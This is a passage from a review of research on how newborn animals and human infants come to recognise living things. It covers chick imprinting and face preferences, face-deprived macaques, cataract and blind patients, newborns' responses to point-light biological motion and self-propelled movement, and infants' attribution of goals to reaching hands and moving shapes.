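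After experimenters destroyed a patch of forebrain called the IMM, chicks lost their learned preference for a coloured box but kept part of their preference for a stuffed hen. Rosa Salva adds that chicks with this damage still became more attracted to the hen over the following day, although they showed no sign of remembering what they had been trained on.

Suppose a chick hatches in the dark and is then put in a lit pen containing only a turning red box. The box has no head, so the preference for heads cannot guide the chick. But newly hatched chicks will approach many kinds of things, as Bateson (2017) notes in *Imprinting and Attachment*, and the box is the most conspicuous thing in the pen. The chick walks over to the box and stays near it, which gives the chick time to learn the box's colour and shape.

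After about a quarter of an hour, the chick may briefly prefer something slightly different. *Visual Imprinting in Birds* describes an experiment in which chicks that had spent 15 minutes with a red or yellow object pressed a pedal to see the other colour, but after an hour they chose the familiar one. This phase might lead a chick with a real hen to look at her from several sides, but it only delays a chick's attachment to a box. The chick still ends up following the box and avoiding unfamiliar things, much as it would have with its mother.

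Chicks also learn which sights belong together. Chicks that saw two unrelated objects alternate every few seconds later took longer to learn that only one of them signalled food than chicks that had seen the objects half an hour apart. The first group had apparently started to treat the two objects as one. The same process would lead a chick raised by a hen to treat her front, side and back as a single thing to follow.

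A chick's first attachment is strong but can change. Chicks imprinted on a green ball came to prefer a blue one after long enough exposure to it, and the same happened with the colours reversed. Later experiments found that the preference for the first object tends to return with time.

The built-in preference can partly correct for early exposure to the wrong object. In an experiment that Rosa Salva describes, chicks exposed to a red box preferred it to a stuffed hen two hours later but had lost that preference by the next day. In another, chicks imprinted on an artificial object switched to a hen after spending time with one, but chicks imprinted on a hen did not switch to the object, even when the first group's initial attachment was stronger.

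A chick that follows a box has learned to do so without any help from its preference for heads, whereas in a chick that follows a duck, the preference has worked as usual but picked out the wrong species. Either mistake is unlikely in a farmyard, where the first heads a chick sees usually belong to its mother and siblings, so a coarse trigger is enough. In other surroundings, the same chick can become attached to something else in an equally orderly way. *Face recognition in newly hatched chicks at the onset of vision* (2015) reports that chicks that spent their first week with only a virtual human face learned to distinguish it from most other human faces.

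### From birds to babies

Judging by these experiments, chicks have a built-in detector for several features in a set arrangement, which answers one objection to Conspec, that such a detector seems too sophisticated to be built in. Kobylkov and Vallortigara also mention zebrafish larvae, which have a dedicated pathway for responding to small moving prey.

Chicks' and babies' preferences are similar in other ways. Rosa Salva, Farroni and colleagues (2011), in *The Evolution of Social Orienting*, showed both species a photograph of a human face and a scrambled image with the same colours and the same mix of coarse and fine detail. Chicks tended to approach the face, and babies looked at it longer. Reversing light and dark also affects the preference in both species.

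A built-in face detector in chicks doesn't prove that babies have one. Babies prefer top-heavy patterns even when they don't look like faces, and chicks apparently don't, so the two species may detect faces differently. The brain recordings from chicks are also hard to apply to humans, because the chick's caudolateral nidopallium has no direct counterpart among the face areas of the human brain. Lorenzi and Vallortigara think birds and mammals may have inherited face detection from a common ancestor or evolved it separately. One species of paper wasp with distinctive faces is specialised for learning them, while a close relative without such markings is not.

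A built-in response to faces also doesn't determine how an animal will treat the creatures that have them. Newly hatched chicks approach two eyes above a beak, but chicks at least a week old react to a pair of eye-like spots as a threat. Tortoises also respond to face-like patterns soon after hatching, although they have no parents to follow. Lorenzi and Vallortigara suggest that the response may help young tortoises disperse.

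Honeybees may be closer to a learner with no built-in interest in faces. With specific training, they can learn to tell faces from other patterns by the arrangement of the features, as vertebrates do, but they have shown no sign of doing so without it. So an animal can learn the category "face" through training even if it has no bias towards faces.

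## Monkeys and people who grew up without seeing faces

Monkeys are much more closely related to people than chicks or bees are. Their brains, like ours, contain face-selective regions, which respond more to faces than to other things. But an infant monkey needs months of care, so experimenters who want to keep it from seeing any faces have to cover the face of everyone who looks after it. Two laboratories have done this with macaques and reached opposite conclusions.

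### Carers in masks

Sugita (2008), in *Face perception in monkeys reared with no exposure to faces*, had masked carers raise infant Japanese macaques for six months to two years. When the monkeys were then shown photographs of faces and objects, they looked more at the faces on average, whether human or monkey. Sugita then let each monkey see only human faces or only monkey faces for a month, and its preference shifted towards the kind it had seen. Sgadò and colleagues take this as evidence that macaques start life with a coarse representation of faces that is not tied to any species, and that experience narrows it.

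*Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation* (Arcaro, Schade and colleagues, 2017) describes three rhesus macaques raised for about a year by carers who wore welders' masks. The carers played with the infants several times a day and gave them toys and furry surrogates that moved when the infants did. A curtain hid the other monkeys in the room, but the infants could hear and smell them. Four control macaques grew up with ordinary social contact.

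Brain scans of the control monkeys showed four or five face-selective regions along the superior temporal sulcus, a groove in the side of the brain. These regions consistently appeared in the same places across scans. The face-deprived monkeys had weak, inconsistent or no face-selective activity. To measure consistency, the team mapped how much more each part of the sulcus responded to faces than to objects, left out the parts that responded more to objects, and compared the maps from different scans. The average correlation between maps was 0.72 in the controls and 0.02 in the deprived monkeys.

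The rest of the deprived monkeys' visual system seemed normal. They had regions for hands, bodies and scenes in roughly the usual places. On average, 311 cubic millimetres of the sulcus responded more to hands than to objects, compared with 202 in the controls. The places where face regions normally form responded to faces, but less than to hands or objects.

Arcaro and colleagues also tracked where the monkeys looked in a large set of photographs, 19 of which had prominent faces and hands. In those 19, all four controls looked more at the faces, and all three deprived monkeys looked more at the hands. In pictures with neither, such as one of a hammer, both groups looked mostly at edges and small dark areas. The team concluded that monkeys learn to look at faces because faces matter in their lives, and that the deprived monkeys had instead learned that hands were the most interesting or important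 things around them.

All three later joined groups of young monkeys and, according to Arcaro and colleagues, integrated normally. If so, a monkey doesn't need an early interest in faces to get along with other monkeys.

### Why the results differ

Arcaro and colleagues see little conflict between their findings and Sugita's. They point out that Sugita's deprived monkeys looked more at faces on average, but the difference was statistically significant only in the control animals. The deprived monkeys' ability to tell faces apart was also not statistically significant. This weakens Sugita's case for a built-in preference, but it isn't evidence that the monkeys had no preference.

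The two species might also differ. Rhesus macaques that grow up normally already prefer faces of their own species at three months, and they may depend more on experience from the start. But Sgadò and colleagues cite work on three-week-old rhesus macaques that had never seen faces, which also suggested an early, coarse representation of faces. The monkeys' age therefore seems more important than their species.

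To avoid giving the deprived monkeys early experience with faces, Arcaro's team showed them no pictures of faces until they were 90 days old. Macaques develop roughly four times as fast as humans, so this is like first testing a baby at about a year. A bias that drew the monkeys' eyes to faces in their first weeks could have disappeared by then, much as Conspec is supposed to stop controlling where human infants look.

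Kobylkov and Vallortigara defend an explanation of this kind. The control monkeys looked at faces well before they had face-selective regions, which suggests that some other part of the brain was directing their eyes. It could have been a detector outside the cortex, which the scans of the cortex would have missed. Kobylkov and Vallortigara also suspect that a long period without faces makes the brain and behaviour develop abnormally, so the deprived monkeys may not show what they were like at birth.

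Arcaro and colleagues reply that a predisposition that needs experience of faces to survive is weak and hard to distinguish from learning. But an experimenter could distinguish the two by testing face-deprived monkeys in their first days of life. Sugita's result is a bigger problem for the idea that a face detector lapsed. Sugita's monkeys had gone at least six months without seeing faces, twice as long as Arcaro's had at their first looking test, so if their preference for faces was real, it hadn't lapsed.

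The tests also differed. Sugita compared looking at faces with looking at objects, whereas Arcaro mainly compared looking at faces with looking at hands in the same photographs. The deprived monkeys had seen gloved hands during feeding and play all their lives, so an interest in hands might have hidden a weaker attraction to faces. Arcaro's team also did not show the monkeys simple patterns of dark blobs, which may catch the attention of a young animal with poor eyesight better than a photograph does.

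The looking test is therefore weak evidence against a built-in bias at birth. Although few animals were scanned, the difference between the groups was large enough to make the scans good evidence that face-selective regions need experience of faces to form or persist. Arcaro and Livingstone (2024) add in *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* that even after the deprived monkeys started to see faces, these regions never became as strong as those of normally raised monkeys.

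### How a face region could grow from a map

Face-selective regions take months to appear even in monkeys that see faces every day. Livingstone, Vincent and colleagues (2017), in *Development of the macaque face-patch system*, repeatedly scanned four normally raised macaques and found stable regions by about 200 days. At one month, the same parts of the brain already responded more to films of monkeys than to films of traffic and landscapes. But they responded about as strongly to films with the monkeys' faces pixelated, so they were probably responding to shapes or movement. The regions became selective mostly by responding less to things other than faces.

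Brain scans can miss a small number of specialised neurons because they measure changes in blood supply across large groups of neurons. Other researchers had recorded from individual face-selective neurons in monkeys only 39 days old. The scans therefore show when whole regions become selective, which may be some time after the first neurons do.

If the face regions are absent at birth, we need to explain why they form in the same places in different monkeys. Arcaro and Livingstone start from maps of the visual field, which newborn macaques already have. In each map, neighbouring patches of visual cortex respond to neighbouring parts of what the monkey sees. A series of these maps extends from the first visual area in the cortex to the places where face regions will form.

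The maps also affect which shapes each patch responds to most. Neurons that serve the centre of gaze each respond to a smaller part of the scene than those that serve the edges. Many of these neurons fire most for a line of a certain length and less if the line continues past it. A tight curve runs in one direction only briefly, so it activates neurons that respond best to short lines. As a result, the centre of the map responds more to small, curved things, and the edges to large, straight ones.

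Suppose an infant monkey often looks straight at its mother's face. The image falls on the centre of the map, where some neurons already respond to round things and might respond just as well to a clock. Each time the infant sees a face, the connections that faces activate get stronger. Inputs that respond to similar features, or to features that often appear together, tend to cluster. After several months, that patch of cortex responds more to faces than to clocks. Scenes extend into peripheral vision, so a region for scenes develops in another part of the map.

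The same process could produce regions for things that evolution can't have prepared the brain for. Monkeys that learned from an early age to tell human symbols apart developed regions for those symbols, in similar places in each monkey. People who can read have a region for text that illiterate people lack, and people who played a lot of Pokémon as children have one that responds to its characters. Learning to detect faces may take even less experience. In *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found face-selective parts in an artificial network trained without pictures of faces, although these parts were less specific to faces than usual.

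Arcaro and Livingstone's theory can explain where face regions form without a built-in template, but it requires infants to look at faces a lot before those regions exist. Arcaro and colleagues attribute this early looking to simple visual preferences, an attraction to movement or living things, and the rewards that faces bring. In a 2018 letter, Livingstone supported Johnson's view that structures below the cortex drive early looking at faces, but rejected "the idea of an actual face template". Although the two sides draw different conclusions about innateness, both allow that something directs an infant's eyes before the cortex has learned much. They disagree about how specific to faces it is.

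### Neurons in the superior colliculus

Livingstone and colleagues scanned infant monkeys and found no preference for faces in two structures below the cortex, the pulvinar and the amygdala, though the amygdala barely responded to any of the pictures. Morton and Johnson placed Conspec mainly in the superior colliculus, and the evidence about that structure comes from recordings of individual neurons.

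In *Neuronal responses to face-like and facial stimuli in the monkey superior colliculus*, Nguyen, Matsumoto and colleagues (2014) recorded from 605 neurons, 216 of which responded to pictures. The neurons responded fastest to three dark blobs on a bright oval, faster than to photographs or drawings of faces. Removing fine detail from the pictures didn't change the responses, as one would expect of a detector that has to work with a newborn's blurry vision.

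Le, Le and colleagues (2020), in *A Prototypical Template for Rapid Face Detection*, tested whether these neurons respond to the layout of a face. The neurons responded more strongly to face-like patterns than to scrambled ones, but Kobylkov and Vallortigara point out that they did not distinguish upright patterns from upside-down ones. This is a serious objection because the main evidence for Conspec is that newborns prefer upright patterns, and neurons that respond equally to both orientations cannot explain that preference by themselves.

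In recordings from the colliculus, Yu, Katz and colleagues (2023) found a preference for faces within 50 milliseconds of a picture appearing, well before the face-selective regions of the cortex respond. *Short-latency preference for faces in the primate superior colliculus* also reports that this activity distinguished faces from other objects about 80% of the time. When the team inactivated the main relay between the eyes and the cortex, the visual responses in the colliculus almost disappeared, so the signals apparently reach it through the early visual areas of the cortex. This is a problem for Morton and Johnson, who thought the cortex did little in a baby's first weeks, though the connections may work differently in newborns.

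The colliculus also responds to things other than faces. In *Express detection of visual objects by primate superior colliculus neurons*, Bogadhi and Hafed (2023) showed monkeys pictures from seven categories of object, along with control images matched for brightness and detail. Every type of neuron they studied responded more strongly to the objects than to the controls. In *Neuronal processing of facial expressions in the primate superior colliculus*, Yu, Katz and Krauzlis (2026) found more specialised responses. One group of neurons quickly began responding more strongly to threatening expressions, and a largely separate group responded more strongly to fearful ones after a delay.

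None of this establishes a built-in detector, because these monkeys had ordinary experience of faces and the colliculus might have learned from it.

### Children born with cataracts

Some babies are born with dense cataracts, cloudy lenses that let in light but no clear patterns. Surgery and contact lenses can give them their first focused view. Mondloch, Lewis and colleagues (2013), in *Infant Face Preferences After Binocular Visual Deprivation*, tested seven such infants within an hour of getting it. Three were 5 to 12 weeks old, and four were older. Like newborns, they looked more towards three squares arranged as a face than towards the same squares upside down, while normally sighted infants of the same ages did not.

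The result needs repeating because so few infants were tested, and the test can't distinguish a face detector from a preference for top-heavy patterns. But it suggests that the newborn's preference can last for weeks or months without patterned vision, and that visual experience normally changes it. This is some evidence against the idea that Arcaro's monkeys lost a similar preference simply because they didn't use it. The monkeys had seen many other things, and this experience could have displaced the preference in a way that cloudy vision does not.

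Early sight seems to matter for expertise with faces. Le Grand, Mondloch and colleagues (2001), in *Early visual experience and face processing*, tested 14 people who had their cataracts removed when they were about two to six months old. After at least nine years of sight, they could tell apart faces with different eyes and mouths as well as other people could, but they were still worse at noticing differences in the spacing between features.

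Gandhi and colleagues (2017), in *Emergence of categorical face perception after extended early-onset blindness*, studied five people who gained sight late in childhood. Immediately after gaining sight, they could not tell pictures of faces from pictures of other things, but they improved markedly over the following months. They had known people by voice and touch for years, so they already had the category "human" and had to learn what human faces looked like. The researchers had them classify pictures and did not measure where they looked, so Conspec may still have helped them.

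### Faces that people touch or hear

People who have been blind from birth also have brain regions that respond selectively to faces. Van den Hurk and colleagues (2017), in *Development of visual category selectivity in ventral visual cortex does not require visual experience*, scanned 14 of them while they listened to sounds associated with faces, bodies, objects and scenes. The four kinds of sound produced different patterns of activity on the underside of the brain, where sighted people have regions for visual categories. These patterns were similar enough to sighted people's that the researchers could use them to predict which kind of picture a sighted person was looking at.

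In *Visual experience is not necessary for the development of face-selectivity in the lateral fusiform gyrus*, Ratan Murty and colleagues (2020) scanned blind people's brains while they felt 3D-printed faces and other objects. A region in about the same place as sighted people's best-known face region responded more to the faces.

These findings are a problem for the idea that face regions develop because faces fall at the centre of gaze. Ratan Murty and colleagues suggest that a region's connections to distant parts of the brain determine where it forms. Arcaro and Livingstone acknowledge the responses in blind people and point out that the organisation of the visual maps also survives blindness. The maps might therefore still influence where a face region develops, but images falling on them cannot explain why it is selective for faces.

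The scans do not show that the regions are built in. Blind adults have spent decades hearing voices and touching faces, including their own, and could have learned from that experience. Arcaro's monkeys could also feel their own faces and hear other monkeys, but they lacked regions selective for pictures of faces. The team tested them only with pictures, so touching a face or hearing a call might have produced a response.

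Even so, people born blind clearly learn to distinguish humans from other things without ever using a visual face detector, so a learner doesn't need one to form the category. Blind learners may still rely on other built-in biases, such as an attraction to voices or touch. They also have unusually good examples to learn from, because other people hold them, feed them and talk to them from their first day.

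## Newborns shown moving dots

People move differently from most other things in a nursery, so a baby could notice them without recognising a face. This is hard to test with real people and objects, because a walking person differs from a rolling ball in shape and colour as well as movement. In 1973 the psychologist Gunnar Johansson isolated the movement by attaching small lights to actors' joints and filming them so that only a dozen or so moving dots were visible. A single frame looks like a random scatter of dots, but adults who see the film recognise a moving person within 200 milliseconds, according to Simion's 2012 lecture *Babies in society*. Psychologists call the pattern of movement in these displays biological motion.

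### A hen made of thirteen dots

Vallortigara, Regolin and Marconato (2005), in *Visually Inexperienced Chicks Exhibit Spontaneous Preference for Biological Motion Patterns*, placed 13 dots on the main joints of a filmed hen and removed her forward movement, so she seemed to walk on a treadmill. They made three other films with the same number of dots:

- In the rigid film, a single frame of the hen turned about a vertical axis, like a statue on a turntable.
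- In the random film, the dots wandered in arbitrary directions at the same average speed as the hen's.
- In the scrambled film, each dot moved exactly as it did in the walking hen, but one centimetre away from its proper place. People who watch this film still see something alive, but not any animal they know.

The team hatched 765 chicks in darkness. Each chick exercised for half an hour on a slow treadmill in a dark room, then spent six minutes in a runway with a film at each end. Chicks stayed closer to the walking hen, the scrambled hen and a walking cat made in the same way than to the rigid or random dots. But they showed no preference for the hen over the scrambled hen or the cat, although cats eat chicks. About 95 chicks took part in each comparison, so the lack of preference between hen and cat is more informative than a null result from a dozen babies.

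Vallortigara and colleagues think the chicks respond to semi-rigid motion, in which some points stay a fixed distance apart while the distance between others changes. An animal's ankle, for example, is always the same distance from its knee but not from its hip. However, chicks liked the scrambled hen just as much, even though most of these fixed distances no longer stay fixed when the dots are moved out of place. The chicks may instead have responded to how each dot moved.

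The preference also seems to depend on what chicks have seen. *Visual exposure to point-light animation induces a predisposed preference to biological motion*, a conference abstract by Miura and Matsushima, describes it as weak, and their own inexperienced chicks did not show it. Two-day-old males did prefer the walking hen after watching moving dots, even when the dots showed only a pendulum or random motion. A still picture had no effect. Chicks that had watched the walking hen also preferred it, so they weren't just choosing whatever was new. Random dots can't teach a chick how animals walk, so the preference still counts as a built-in bias, much like the preference for stuffed hens that emerges after running in a wheel. But Miura and Matsushima also found some preference for the hen over the cat, particularly in females, which makes it less certain that chicks treat all walking animals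 alike.

### The same hen shown to babies

In *A predisposition for biological motion in the newborn baby*, Simion, Regolin and Bulf (2008) showed the hen films to two-day-old babies, who might already have seen people walk but were very unlikely to have seen a hen.

In the first experiment, babies got used to either the walking hen or the random dots. They then looked more at the other film, so they could tell the two apart, according to National Geographic's *Newborn babies have a preference for the way living things move*. In the second, 12 babies saw both films side by side and spent 60% of their looking time on the hen. In the third, 13 babies looked longer at the hen upright than upside down (p < 0.05).

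The newborns in the second experiment may only have preferred dots that move together. The third experiment is some evidence against this, because the upside-down hen is as well coordinated as the upright one. *Biological motion preference in humans at birth* (Bardi, Regolin and Simion, 2011) provides more evidence. Newborns in that study looked longer at the walking hen than at the rigid one, whose dots also move together. After habituation, another group could tell the walking hen from the scrambled hen, but a further group had no preference between them.

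Babies therefore notice how the dots are arranged, but their preference seems to depend on how each dot moves. In their 2011 review, Simion and colleagues point out that the walking hen's dots swing like pendulums or trace ellipses, whereas the rigid hen's dots slide back and forth in straight lines.

The movement of the feet may explain why turning the hen upside down matters. A walking animal lifts its feet and lets them swing down under gravity, and in an upside-down film they appear to fall upwards. Nikolaus Troje and Cord Westhoff found that adults could tell which way a scrambled walker was facing as long as the dots from its legs were the right way up. They proposed that vertebrates share a "life detector" that responds to such movements. Chang and Troje compared the life detector to Conspec, and compared a separate system that learns what whole bodies look like to Conlern.

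The evidence for a response to gravity is much weaker in newborns. It comes mostly from the 13 babies in the third experiment. Turning a display upside down changes the path of every dot as well as the apparent direction of gravity, so the babies may have preferred some other feature of the upright film.

### Results that complicate the preference

All these films showed an animal walking on the spot, which animals rarely do. Bidet-Ildei, Kitromilides and colleagues (2014), in *Preference for point-light human biological motion in newborns*, showed three-day-olds a human walker made of dots. The babies preferred the walker to random dots when both stayed in place, but not when both travelled across the screen. They also preferred a travelling walker to one walking on the spot, and travelling random dots to random dots that stayed in place.

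Bidet-Ildei and colleagues conclude that an attraction to things that move from place to place comes first in development. This attraction may also have been strong enough to hide a weaker preference for the walker. Either way, a newborn who watches someone walk by may be responding mainly to the person's movement across the room. The way limbs move could matter more when a parent leans over the cot and stays there.

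In another experiment, newborns looked longer at the less natural movement. A person's hand slows down in tight curves, so it changes speed as it draws an ellipse but not as it draws a circle. Méary, Kitromilides and colleagues (2007), in *Four-Day-Old Human Neonates Look Longer at Non-Biological Motions*, showed babies a dot that obeyed this rule beside one that broke it. The unnatural dot went round either a circle with the changes of speed that suit an ellipse, or an ellipse at the steady speed that suits a circle. The 51 babies in the final sample looked at the unnatural dot for 26.1 seconds and the natural one for 20.5 (p = 0.03). A preference for changes of speed can't explain this, because the unnatural dot moved at a steady speed in half the conditions.

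Méary and colleagues suggest that the unnatural dot may have violated the babies' expectations or been harder to see properly. They had predicted that babies would treat the two dots differently, but not which one the babies would look at longer. If longer looking at a hen means attraction and longer looking at an unnatural dot means surprise, almost any difference could count as evidence that newborns are sensitive to living movement. The two results don't directly contradict each other, since a dot going round an ellipse looks little like a walking animal. But it would be wrong to say that newborns prefer natural movement in general.

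A more recent study with human walkers is also hard to interpret. In *Newborns' perception of approach and withdrawal from biological movement*, Roberti, Addabbo and colleagues (2024) showed 24 newborns one film at a time. The babies looked at a walker coming towards them for 14.5 seconds on average and at one going away for 10 seconds. Overall, they looked at scrambled dots for as long as at human figures, but when both were moving away, they looked at the scrambled dots for longer.

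Roberti and colleagues see this as an early predisposition towards social closeness. However, the babies did not look significantly longer at the approaching person than at approaching scrambled dots, which they should have done if they found an approaching person especially attractive. The unusual result was their lack of interest in the person walking away, which suggests that the arrangement of the dots can affect newborns' looking, contrary to the simplest version of the single-dot account.

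### Things that move by themselves

Besides walking, another sign of life is starting to move without a push. Adults often see even a plain shape as alive if it starts moving this way. Di Giorgio, Lunghi and colleagues (2016), in *Visual cues of motion that trigger animacy perception at birth*, tested whether newborns notice this kind of motion. A thesis by Lunghi gives the details.

Twelve newborns, about 40 hours old on average, watched two films of a grey disc moving between two grey rectangles. In one film, the disc sat still for half a second, started moving and disappeared behind the far rectangle. In the other, it came out from behind the first rectangle already moving and stopped before it reached the second, so the babies never saw what had made it start moving. They looked at the first film for 41.6 seconds and the second for 33.8 (p = 0.039), and ten of the 12 preferred the first.

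The films also differed in how they ended. Lunghi checked whether babies were drawn to the first film when the disc started moving or when it began to disappear, and found no reliable effect of either. With 12 babies, these checks could have missed a modest effect.

A second group of 12 newborns did not prefer a disc that turned round by itself to one that turned round after hitting a rectangle, although 13 other babies could tell the two events apart after habituation. If newborns were looking for things that cause their own movement, they should have shown this preference too. They may therefore be attracted to something that starts from rest, without any idea of what made it start.

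Di Giorgio, Lunghi and colleagues (2021), in *Newborns’ sensitivity to speed changes as a building block for animacy perception*, then compared a disc moving at a constant speed with one that changed speed. They tested 48 newborns in four groups:

| Change in speed | Average share of looking at the disc that changed speed |
|---|---|
| Speeds up | 47.8% |
| Slows down | 49.4% |
| Speeds up, then slows down | 55.1% |
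| Slows down, then speeds up | 49.3% |

Only the third group showed a significant preference (p = 0.033). One such result in four small experiments would normally be weak evidence, but this one is somewhat more convincing because the same sequence also makes objects look most alive to adults, and chicks prefer it too. Lemaire and Vallortigara (2022), in *Life is in motion (through a chick's eye)*, report that two further studies replicated the chicks' preference for objects that change speed. Di Giorgio and colleagues add that this preference disappears when something hides the moment of change. Chicks also prefer an object they have seen start moving by itself to one they have seen pushed by another object.

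### Seeing a whole body

To see a walking person in a set of dots, an infant has to combine the dots' movements into a body. Babies seem to learn this over several months, during which their preference for walking figures does not grow steadily. In *A Longitudinal Investigation of Preferential Attention to Biological Motion*, Sifre and colleagues (2018) tested infants repeatedly between two and 24 months of age. At two months, infants spent 46.5% of their looking time on an upright figure rather than an upside-down one, which was not significantly different from chance. The share was 56.4% at three months and 64.1% at 24 months. According to *Three Months-Old’ Preferences for Biological Motion Configuration and Its Subsequent Decline*, Fox and McDaniel similarly found in 1982 that two-month-olds had no preference between a walker and a set of moving dots.

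In *I like the way you move*, Lunghi and Di Giorgio (2024) propose that structures below the cortex direct newborns' eyes to living movement, and that the cortex takes over at two or three months. That could explain why the preference disappears and comes back, as the preference for faces seems to do. But the newborn and two-month results come from different babies, and nobody has recorded which parts of a newborn's brain respond to these films.

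Simion and colleagues review how infants come to use the whole figure. Three-month-olds responded mainly to relations between nearby dots in a human walker, while five-month-olds responded to the timing of the whole pattern. Five-month-olds could also tell a normal walker from one with the dots' positions and timing disrupted, but only when the displays were upright. At six and nine months, infants who had got used to a dot walker looked longer when it seemed to walk through a table, so they apparently saw a solid body. Lunghi and Di Giorgio add that by six months the brain responds differently to intact and scrambled walkers.

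Five-month-olds did not notice similar disruptions in a walking cat or a spider. They may have learned how bodies move by watching people, whom most babies see far more often than cats or spiders. A built-in guide to human bodies that matures after birth could also explain the result. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to test infants who had seen a lot of some other animal.

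### Early orienting and autism

If babies rely on these biases to learn about people, those with weaker biases might learn less. Mark Johnson suggested that a problem in the structures that guide newborns to faces could disrupt the later development of the brain areas that process social information, and might contribute to autism. In a 2009 study by Klin and colleagues, two-year-olds with autism did not turn preferentially towards biological motion. They attended instead to physical coincidences that other children ignored, such as events that happened at the same time. But by age two, a difference in attention could be a result of autism rather than one of its causes.

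Researchers have therefore tested younger infants who are more likely to be autistic, usually because they have an autistic older sibling. Lunghi and Di Giorgio cite reports that these infants look at biological motion in unusual ways, as newborns and at four months. They also say it is controversial whether these differences could predict autism. Even if the differences are real, they might be an early sign of autism without affecting what a child learns.

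None of these studies shows that weaker orienting prevents a child from forming the category "human". Autistic people can tell people from objects, and many have close relationships. Weaker orienting might instead affect how much a child watches people or how easily the child reads faces and gestures. To find out, researchers would have to measure babies' orienting from birth and later test what the same children know about people separately from how much they look at people.

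### Animals rather than people

The biases in these experiments don't reliably pick out humans in particular. Chicks approached a cat, babies watched a hen, and both were attracted to plain shapes that changed speed. Lemaire and Vallortigara report that spiders and several kinds of fish can also distinguish biological motion from other motion. A robot vacuum cleaner starts from rest, changes speed and crosses the room, so it would meet several of the conditions that attract a newborn, whereas a sleeping parent would meet none. In most homes, though, nearly all the animals a baby sees moving are people.

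## Infants watching hands reach and shapes chase

A baby who notices that something is alive still has to work out what it is doing. Adults usually explain an action by its goal, saying that a woman crossed the kitchen to get the kettle and hardly noticing how her legs moved. Since the 1990s psychologists have tested whether infants also interpret movement in terms of goals, and whether they do so only when a person is moving.

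### A hand, a rod and a claw

In an experiment Amanda Woodward published in 1998, an infant faces a small stage with two toys on it, such as a ball on the right and a bear on the left. A person reaches in and grasps the ball, then repeats this six to fourteen times, until the infant begins to lose interest. A curtain then hides the stage, and when it rises the toys have changed places. The person now either reaches left for the ball or reaches right, as before, and grasps the bear.

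Thomas, Steele and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Infants Experience Caregiving*, explain why swapping the toys matters. Reaching left for the ball changes more of what the infant sees, because the arm takes a new path. But if the infant thinks the person wants the ball, taking the bear is the surprising event. Nine-month-olds and six-month-olds looked longer when the person took the bear, and five-month-olds showed the same pattern more weakly. Three-month-olds, who can't yet pick things up without help, look equally long at the two events in tests like this.

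Woodward then replaced the hand with a rod about the size of an arm. When the rod touched the toy, nine-month-olds did not look longer at a change of toy. Neither did six-month-olds when a mechanical claw with moving digits grasped the toy. The rod and the claw drew attention to one toy just as the hand had, so the infants who saw the hand had probably learned more than a connection between a movement and a toy. Woodward concluded that young infants reason differently about human action and the motion of objects.

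Infants also seem to attach the goal to a particular person. Thomas and colleagues report that infants are surprised when the same person switches from the ball to the bear, but not when a new person takes the bear. In *Core Intuitions of Psychological Non-Contradiction* (2026), nine-month-olds learned whether two hands belonged to one person or two, then saw one hand stop the other from taking a block. The study concludes that infants expect an individual to act coherently, which requires assigning goals to the hands' owner.

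Woodward's results suggest that infants first see goals in human hands. But a claw looks like a tool as well as being nonhuman, and infants may have treated it as something that somebody else was moving. Hofer, Hauf and Aschersleben found in 2005 that nine-month-olds did see a goal in a claw's movements once they had watched a person operate it.

### A circle that jumps a barrier

Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues (1995), in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, had already found that infants can see a goal in the movement of a shape, without a hand. Twelve-month-olds watched a cartoon in which a small circle repeatedly jumped over a barrier to reach a large circle. After the barrier disappeared, they looked longer when the small circle still jumped than when it went straight to the large one.

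Gergely and colleagues thought the infants had worked out that the circle was trying to reach the other circle, and expected it to take the shortest available route. To check whether a jump in an empty space is just more interesting to watch, they first showed a control group the same jump with the barrier off to one side, so the circle had no reason to jump. These infants looked about equally at the two tests.

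Other experiments extended the finding to nine-month-olds. Thomas and colleagues reported that eight-month-olds who saw a character jump over a barrier three times its own height also expected the jumping to stop once the barrier was gone, although no infant of that age can jump. Liu and Spelke reported in 2017 that six-month-olds also expect efficient action.

An infant can see that the circle has a goal without thinking that it has a mind. *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998) distinguishes saying that the chicken crossed the road to get to the other side, which mentions only the road and the outcome, from saying that it crossed because it wanted to be on the other side, which mentions a mental state. The paper argues that infants start with explanations of the first kind and later extend them into the second. An infant who expects the circle to go straight may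 therefore understand only that the movement leads somewhere and that the barrier was in the way.

The two lines of research are in tension. If infants at first see goals only in human hands, they should not attribute one to a circle, but if any movement towards an outcome were enough, six-month-olds should have seen a goal in the claw's movement. Researchers have tried to resolve this by asking how infants come to understand reaching and what makes an unfamiliar object look like an agent.

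### Mittens that pick up toys

Infants start to understand reaching at about the age when they start to reach, and the two may be related. Woodward and others have argued that infants understand other people's actions by performing the same actions.

In 2005, Sommerville, Woodward and Needham gave three-month-olds mittens covered in Velcro, which stuck to toys when the infants swiped at them, so for a few minutes the infants could pick things up. Infants who played with the mittens before watching Woodward's test looked longer when the actor, who also wore a mitten, switched to the other toy, but infants who watched first and played afterwards did not. Gerson and Woodward later found that watching someone else use the mittens did not have the same effect as using them.

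These experiments are good evidence that a little practice changes how infants interpret a reach, but it is less clear what the practice teaches. In 2013 Skerry, Carey and Spelke let three-month-olds use sticky mittens to get toys with nothing in the way. The infants then watched an actor reach over a barrier, and later looked longer when her reach was needlessly indirect. They had never had to reach around anything, so the mittens probably didn't teach them that people take efficient routes. The practice may only have helped them recognise that the toy was the goal.

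*Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches* (Woo, 2023) offers another explanation for why three-month-olds fail Woodward's test. When a person reaches repeatedly for a ball on the right, she could be after the ball or after whatever is on the right. Older infants assume she wants the ball. Three-month-olds didn't assume this, but they learned quickly from clear evidence. After seeing someone reach for one object wherever it was, they expected her to reach for that object again, and after seeing her reach to one place whatever was there, they expected her to return to that place. They formed neither expectation when her arm only moved passively. On this account, infants who can't yet reach already treat reaching as aimed at something, and they later learn that people usually reach for things rather than places.

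Infants also see goals in movements that no human body could make. The brain-imaging study *Goal representation in the infant brain* found that an area towards the front of the parietal lobe responded to the goals of actions that infants couldn't perform themselves. So practice with reaching probably helps infants interpret reaching, but it can't be the only way they come to see goals.

### What makes an object look like an agent

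Newborns are attracted to some things that start moving by themselves, and infants a few months older draw conclusions from this kind of motion. Yuyan Luo and Renée Baillargeon reported in 2005 that five-month-olds attributed a goal to a self-propelled box that kept approaching one object rather than another. In 2011 Luo found the same in three-month-olds. If that result holds, infants can see a goal in a moving box at an age when they fail Woodward's original test with a human hand. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that they see goals in hands first.

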